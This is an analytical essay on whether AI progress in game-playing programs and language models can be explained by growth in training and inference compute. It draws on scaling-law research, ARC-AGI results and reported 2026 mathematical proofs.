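A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Libratus needed about 1,200 times as many core-hours to train as Pluribus, and 50 times as many cores to play. The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence* puts the cost of training Pluribus at about $150, on a single 64-core server. Fortune (2019) gives 128,400 core-hours, probably a misprint, since 64 cores running for eight days supply only about 12,300.

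Both programs prepared a general strategy in advance and refined it during play. Pluribus saved compute partly by looking only a limited distance ahead when it refined its strategy.

Pluribus was a new achievement, but a chart of raw win rates would show a slight decline from Libratus. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that this was not quite as high as Libratus's win rate in two-player games.

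Adjusting for training compute makes Pluribus look much better. In the straight-line model, each tenfold increase in compute adds k points, so cutting compute 1,200-fold should have lowered performance by about 3k points. Since Pluribus still beat professionals, better software must have made up the difference. If the two programs had been equally strong at the same game, the compute-equivalent gain would have been about 1,200.

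But they played different games with different aims. In two-player poker, a program can aim for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. With six players this guarantee no longer holds, because each player might choose a different equilibrium and their combined strategies might not form one. Facebook AI and the university therefore designed Pluribus to beat strong human players over many hands. The figure of 1,200 could be too low, because six-player poker has far more possible situations, or too high, because Libratus may have used much of its compute to get close to an equilibrium. To measure the gain properly, researchers would have to train a program on the two-player game with Pluribus's method until it matched Libratus.

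## Do language-model jumps disappear when plotted against training compute?

Language models allow a comparison that Dota 2 did not, because developers often train one design at many sizes and publish the results. Up to about 2023, the jumps largely disappear when performance is plotted against training compute. OpenAI's plots showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 on or near smooth curves, although both looked like leaps to the public. Since then, the leading models have improved faster than their known training compute can explain, and companies have disclosed little about the compute used for most of the 2026 models.

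### Prediction error and compute

A language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls smoothly with compute, provided that model size and data grow along with it:

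L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a cut of about 11%. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, though they are fits to data and could fail outside the range tested.

For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues trained eight versions of one design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 130 times as much as the version closest in size to GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. Plotted against training compute, the losses of all eight fall close to a single power law. OpenAI had in effect applied the method behind a small model with far more compute, which researchers can seldom afford to do, and the extra compute explained nearly all of the reduction in loss.

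OpenAI correctly forecast the final loss of GPT-4 (2023) in advance by fitting a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. People who followed exam results still saw a leap, because GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom tenth of human candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 scored near the top tenth.

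The best evidence for the "bought with compute" argument is that GPT-4 lay on a curve fitted to smaller versions of GPT-4. This shows that GPT-4's method scaled smoothly, but not that GPT-3's method would have done about as well with the same compute. It probably would not have, because in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models of GPT-3's generation were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Their Chinchilla model had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier DeepMind model and used about the same compute, but it scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, compared with 60% for the earlier model.

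### From loss to capability

The argument also needs a smooth link between compute and what models can do, because few people care about loss for its own sake. A combined index such as the ECI is a fairer test of this than any one benchmark, because each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues built the score behind the ECI without using compute or dates, so any relation between the index and compute is a finding rather than an assumption. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimate both from 1,324 results across 179 models.

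The raw index has no dramatic jumps. The best score rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale. GPT-5 (2.65) scored 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 (1.60), which is about two years of growth at that rate, and it came out nearly two and a half years later.

The score also predicts a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their score to the logarithm of the time horizon on 60% of the models. When tested on the rest, the line accounted for about 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). It predicts a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

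Time horizons follow training compute closely within a family of models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. If each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level, a single slope explains 91% of the remaining variation across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

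The line flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the largest models too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raises the figure to 95%. The researchers do not call the result decisive, since it covers only two model families and some flattening remains.

So within a model family, capability seems to follow the logarithm of compute, though the evidence for the ECI itself is partly indirect. The slope is less certain. Epoch AI's estimate of yearly software progress from the ECI work ranges from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. As in the game-playing example, an uncertain slope makes the residual uncertain too.

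### Jumps that stay on a compute axis

Some abilities appeared suddenly even when plotted against compute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

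Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates many of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. For a ten-token answer, the score rises from under 1% to 11% as p goes from 60% to 80%, then to 90% as p reaches 99%.

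We can test this on GPT-3's arithmetic results. Tom Brown and colleagues asked their models to add three-digit numbers and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| | 13-billion-parameter version | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Sums entirely correct | under 10% | 80% |
| Implied accuracy per digit, for three-digit answers | under 46% | 93% |
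| Implied accuracy per digit, for four-digit answers | under 56% | 95% |

With 14 times the compute, the score rose at least eightfold, while the implied accuracy per digit only about doubled. Scoring therefore accounts for much of the jump. But the error rate still fell abruptly, from about one in every two digits to about one in 14, given that loss fell by only about 12% between the two models. The calculation is rough because a carrying mistake affects more than one digit and GPT-3 reads numbers in chunks of varying length.

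The all-or-nothing score is also defensible. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the jump is real for someone who wants to know when a model becomes useful. Schaeffer and colleagues' point matters more to a forecaster, who could have seen the improvement coming by counting correct digits.

Later work partly supported both views. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. David Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated results across one order of magnitude of compute. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set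 of hard tasks and by about 18 for individual tasks.

If an ability appears only below a certain loss, then for a given method it appears only above a certain amount of compute. A developer can gain such an ability by adding compute alone, but the jump remains when we plot performance against compute. The straight-line model describes broad averages much better than single skills.

### More capability from the same compute

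The improvement from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b is harder to explain by compute, because training compute did not increase. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI reports between 80% and 85% for gpt-oss-20b, released five years later, depending on how long the model reasons before it answers. Its training took roughly 210,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed, that is 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. Growth in training compute therefore explains none of the gap, though the extra reasoning may explain some of it.

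GPT-5 is a similar case at the frontier. Ho and colleagues score it 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, about a year of progress at the usual rate, although it came out less than six months later and used less training compute. It also slightly outscored Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used around five times as much compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Epoch AI uses this example to show how unreliable such comparisons can be, since two companies can have software of different quality at the same date.

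Other models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the most likely reason. Companies replaced raw web pages with carefully selected text and with exercises written by other models. The gains were probably uneven. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. Progress on a fourth measure did not speed up, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

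Training on other models' output also complicates the compute count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The published figure for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one. If gpt-oss-20b learned from a stronger model, part of its advantage over GPT-3 comes from the compute used to train that model. OpenAI has not described any such training in detail.

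### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 in late December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1. Neither set a clear overall record, but they caused more alarm than most models that did, because the quoted cost of training V3 was under $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

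DeepSeek's technical report shows how it arrived at the figure, assuming that an hour on one Nvidia H800 chip costs $2.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also leaves out salaries, chip purchases, and R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The figure is roughly what someone with the finished recipe would pay to rent chips and repeat the run. Commentators were comparing it with American companies' total budgets.

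Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before V3 for "a few $10M's" and was still clearly better. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. Allowing another factor of two because V3 was weaker, he concluded that a cost eight times lower would be exactly on trend. V3's cost of $5.6 million fits that trend if Sonnet cost $45 million, but is higher than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost $30 million. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Amodei gave no exact figure for Sonnet. He also runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China.

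DeepSeek and Meta published enough detail to compare V3's training compute with that of Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama, about 12 times as much, yet the two models scored within a tenth of a point of each other on MMLU in DeepSeek's tests. At Amodei's estimate of a fourfold efficiency gain per year, a 12-fold saving equals about 21 months of progress, and V3 came out five months after Llama. Even this comparison, which favors V3, puts it about 16 months ahead of that trend. The gap also partly reflects how much compute Meta's design needed.

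Epoch AI finds it similarly unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to o1's performance so quickly, if software improves several-fold a year and especially if DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. DeepSeek's result would barely show in a plot of the best raw performance over time. Adjusting for compute makes the gain visible, but it mostly continued an existing trend.

### Do time horizons grow in proportion to compute?

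Whitfill and colleagues make the most formal case that compute sets the pace. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI spent on research and training also grew exponentially. They derive a causal link between the two as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A measures the quality of the software.
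2. Software improves through experiments, at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. If β is greater than one, improvements become harder to find as software gets better.
3. When E grows at a steady rate for long enough, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast, on a logarithmic scale.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon equals a constant multiplied by the growth rate of that total.

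The fourth step means that if compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. If compute grows more slowly after about 2028, as OpenAI projects, models that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The second step, on which much depends, leaves out researchers' labour, whether human or AI. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the model therefore rules out by assumption a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. In an appendix they add labour and find that the main result holds if labour grows about as fast as compute. They cannot separate these possibilities using their historical evidence, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates stay in proportion on a logarithmic scale. A sharp change in one of the quantities, such as the one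 in 2026, is a better test.

### Did compute speed up too?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace.

The measurements have weaknesses, but these don't seem to explain the speed-up. METR's earlier set of tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed an earlier set of results, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder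 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the same proportional increase in time horizon can correspond to different increases in task difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. More recent doublings required larger increases in difficulty, which suggests that progress has accelerated more than the horizons show. The finding also fits poorly with the smooth power law between effective compute and time horizon that Whitfill and colleagues infer.

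In their data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. For the model to account for a doubling time of 3.6 months, research compute would now have to be growing about tenfold a year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, so the number of operations is growing roughly 4.5-fold at OpenAI and sixfold at Anthropic. At those rates, the model predicts a doubling every 4.6 to 5.5 months. Faster compute growth could therefore explain part of the drop from seven months to 3.6, but not all of it. The comparison is loose because the spending totals also cover serving customers and the growth rates are averages over several years.

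In an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from their report that lists training compute among the internal figures Anthropic shared.

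The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its independence from training compute. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

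This finding alone does not refute Whitfill and colleagues, because their model includes both training compute and experiment compute. If Anthropic's experiments used far more compute while its training runs grew as before, the model would still predict faster progress. Tadepalli similarly argues that research compute accounts for much of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead emphasises labour. She reasons that if overall progress doubled while training compute grew at its old pace, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. On either account, recent Claude models would rise above the old line on a plot of capability against training compute.

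### The missing compute figures

Outsiders cannot draw that plot for most of the 2026 frontier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published by Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from published details |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
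| GPT-5 (2025) | about 10^26 | Rough comparison with Grok 4 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Upper limit disclosed by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's and Google's leading models of 2026 | unknown | No figure from the developers |

Anthropic's limit is the most useful information about 2026. Some of the Claude models below it set records, so adjusting for compute in the final training run increases their lead over Grok 4. But the limit doesn't give each model's training compute, so nobody can use it to estimate a slope or a particular model's residual. Prices are a poor substitute because they also reflect demand and profit. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Claude Mythos as for its earlier models, which suggests a larger network but doesn't establish one.

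Gaps in the compute data could cause the analysis to overstate some jumps and miss others. A company might use a very large model to teach a smaller one, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Counting the larger model's training compute would move the smaller one to the right on the plot and shrink its residual. An unusually efficient model drops out of the analysis if its size is unknown. The models with known compute are mostly older or come from companies that publish their designs, so the smooth curves describe a part of the field that no longer sets most of the records.

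## Do the gains of reasoning models disappear when inference compute is counted?

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer each question, which has grown enormously since OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Inference compute accounts for much of their gain on some tests, including 63% to 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord examined. But models without this training could not have used the extra compute as effectively. Inference compute also can't explain most of the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026, because they took too little of it.

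### Ways to spend more on one answer

A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates. Generating 50,000 tokens before answering uses about a hundred times as much compute as generating 500 with the same model. The longer text lets the model work in small steps, identify mistakes and try another approach.

A developer can also run the model many times and pick the best attempt. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepSeek model on a set of real software problems. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt per problem to 56% with 250.

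Someone still has to find the correct attempt. A computer can often check a program or a formal proof. Without such a check, developers take a majority vote or ask another model to judge, and both methods fail when the model keeps making the same mistake. In Brown's tests on mathematics questions, these methods stopped improving after about a hundred attempts.

A third option is a team of agents, in which many copies of a model work on parts of a problem at once and share their results. Game programs used extra compute in a similar way long before language models did. AlphaGo, for example, ran on a cluster.

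A reasoning model therefore has a curve of scores against cost instead of one score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* plots these curves by connecting a model's results at different reasoning levels, and they typically flatten as thinking time rises. Headlines usually report the highest score on the newest model's curve. If we compare that score with a low-cost result from an older model, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the better model and how much from the higher spending.

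### o3's two scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two compute settings (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

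| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so the extra money bought more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute raised the score by 12 percentage points, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase. People solved puzzles of the same kind for about $5 each.

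Chollet argued that compute alone could not explain o3's result, and that giving GPT-4 more compute would not have produced the same scores. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, after four years of much larger training runs.

That is probably right about training compute, but more inference compute could improve the older models' results considerably. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He got about 50% on the public puzzles, where o3 later scored 82.8% at its lower compute setting. So repeated attempts, along with Greenblatt's elaborate prompts, closed roughly half the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

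The comparison also overstates o3's advantage because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Specialised programs were not far behind o3. A large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on another private set of puzzles. o3 was a big advance for general-purpose language models, but a much smaller one over the best previous results on this test.

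### The same score for under a dollar

Later models passed o3's higher score of 87.5% for far less money. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than o3. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at about 52 cents a puzzle, nearly 9,000 times cheaper than o3 and a tenth of what people had cost.

The raw record reached 87.5% in December 2024, and the record for systems spending at most a dollar per puzzle reached it by February 2026. OpenAI's heavy spending therefore brought the result forward by at most 14 months.

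Chips get cheaper by about 1.5-fold a year, which explains little of that fall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That drop includes the effects of software gains and profit margins as well as chips, but is still far short of 9,000-fold. Newer models also needed far fewer tokens per puzzle, and some had probably trained on many puzzles of the same kind.

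ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of puzzles that Chollet's organisation introduced in 2025, gives some protection against that. The organisation expected o3 to score under 30% on it even with high compute. The o3 that OpenAI later released, which ARC Prize notes was not the version tested in December 2024, scored 6.5% at 83 cents a puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

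ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a compute limit for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents per puzzle. If the 2026 entries worked under the same limit, a score far beyond o3 on harder puzzles cost about a ten-thousandth as much as o3's record. But these systems were purpose-built, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than o3's.

### Ord's objection to logarithmic charts

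OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart of its accuracy against inference compute, on which the points rose in a straight line. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord pointed out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so steady gains required exponentially more compute. The higher of o3's two compute settings used about 170 times as much compute as the lower.

Many people replied that o3's cost hardly mattered because prices would soon fall. The cost of the score did fall within a year, but lower prices do not make the curve any less flat. In an April thread, Ord (2025) noted that the estimate for the lower setting had risen from $20 a puzzle to $200. The organisers had no official price for o3 and had switched to that of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. They later used the price of o3-pro, which brought the estimate down to $26. The number of tokens never changed, so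 the estimates differed only because of the price list used.

Others argued that even poor returns can be worthwhile when an answer is valuable only if it is good enough. If $100 buys a failed proof and $100,000 buys a correct one, the thousandfold increase is well worth paying. This argument is strong for research problems, where one success can be worth a great deal, but weak for everyday questions.

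Ord's objection also applies to training. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a summary of his essays describes the returns to scaling up training as extremely poor, even though this scaling has been a huge success. But a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, which isn't possible with inference.

The industry can move further along such a curve as its capacity to run AI agents grows. By Epoch AI's measure, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic, because a chip generating tokens often waits for data.

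Suppose the number of answers stayed the same and all new capacity went into using more compute for each one. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about three years and four months to give every answer 170 times as much compute, the difference between o3's two settings. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take almost five and a half years. Large one-off increases, like the one for o3, are therefore much easier than a lasting increase for every user.

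### Raising the curve

Reasoning models use extra tokens, but developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated that the early models' gains were equivalent to those from a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

That figure includes two effects, which Ord tried to separate. Like Ho and Berg, he compared two Anthropic models, treating the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model for the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens written. The reasoning model's scores rose in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the base model's score lay below that line. Ord attributed the vertical distance from the base model's score up to the line to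 training, since that gain needs no extra tokens, and the rest of the rise along the line to inference compute.

By this method, Ord (2025) attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the total gain on three benchmarks to inference compute. If the tenfold gain applied equally to each benchmark and scores followed the straight-line model, reinforcement learning at a fixed number of tokens would improve scores only as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 2.3. If the reasoning model also had a better base than Ord assumed, reinforcement learning's share of the gain would be smaller still.

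But the division of the gains between training and inference depends on which change is counted first. Ord counts the reinforcement learning first and then the extra tokens. In the opposite order, the base model would get the extra tokens before it had learned to use them well, and without a separate search program like Greenblatt's, it might have gained very little. Almost all the improvement would then be credited to the training. Ord acknowledges the connection by describing the larger share as inference scaling that the training enabled. In the simple model, reinforcement learning mainly raised k, the return to inference compute, rather than b.

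Training the reasoning models also took compute. Epoch AI says that public data on the compute used after the main training run are too sparse to show a trend, and that existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture gains from this stage. The tenfold figure may therefore partly reflect extra training compute that nobody outside the companies has counted.

Developers can sometimes raise the curve of score against inference compute without any training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed its record of the game when that grew too long. The score tripled, and the model became more efficient. The curve would show this as a gain in software, although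 the model had not changed.

### Trading training for inference

Since both kinds of compute raise performance, a developer can often replace some of one with some of the other. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes and let each search by different amounts. For programs of equal strength, the results followed a simple rule:

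log10(inference compute) = −1.2·log10(training compute) + constant

The constant is larger for stronger play. With ten times the training compute, the program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, until it was hardly searching at all.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often people use the system. Suppose one model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. At Jones's rate, an equally good model could take 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per answer. The second model uses an extra 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP less per answer, so its total compute is lower after about 64 billion answers. A popular chatbot might well give that many, but for one difficult proof it makes far more sense to use more compute at inference.

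In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques and found that the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute depends on how easily answers can be checked. When answers are easy to check, as with programs that a computer can test, repeated attempts could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute, but this takes about six orders of magnitude more inference compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts could replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute, using roughly one and a half orders of magnitude more inference compute.

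*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), found that the benefit of extra inference compute also depends on how difficult the problem is. On mathematics problems that a small language model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute let it outperform a model about 14 times larger with the same total compute. On the hardest problems, which the small model rarely solved, more training worked better. The advantage of inference compute also shrank when the models had many questions to answer.

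These rates mean that adjusting for only one kind of compute can mislead. A small model that runs for hours on each problem looks efficient on a plot of training compute and wasteful on a plot of inference compute. The results of Snell and colleagues also suggest a limit to how much inference compute can help, since more attempts are useful only if the model has some chance of success.

### Proofs of open problems

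Open mathematical problems test that limit because years of human effort had failed to solve them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. At the earlier rate of less than one a year, that many would have taken over 30 years, so the jump easily passes the ten-year test that AlphaGo's failed. However, human mathematicians produced the earlier trend, so there is no earlier compute to remove from it.

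Compute figures exist for some of the results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours while solving the problem, and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the proof's share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so its actual costs may have been quite different.

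Besides using the tokens, OpenAI deployed 10,000 agents, and its researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

Even this effort used little compute compared with training a frontier model. If the model had between 100 billion and a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, at most 0.3% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This estimate leaves out the compute the agents used to read one another's 2.7 million messages.

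The hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October each took far less compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

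| | Navier–Stokes | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | Usually one |
| Tokens written | 130 billion | 1–20 million |
| Approximate price | $6.5 million | $100–$1,000 |

The average should also include failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about one for every 11 attempts. It describes 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If each failure took as long as a success, the average rises to about 32 hours and $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. Even $11,000 is less than a university would spend on a few months of a researcher's time.

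Inference compute cannot explain most of these October results. Customers had been able to buy hours of thinking from earlier models since late 2024, but those models did not produce hundreds of major proofs. The new model did much more with a similar amount of thinking, so the jump remains when results are plotted against inference compute. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so we cannot place it on a plot against training compute or say what made it better.

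The Navier–Stokes result is harder to judge because OpenAI used both a new model and a huge amount of inference. It can be partly compared with work that used older models. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.6 Sol, before their own breakthrough in August. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours. But the two groups proved somewhat different results, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have.

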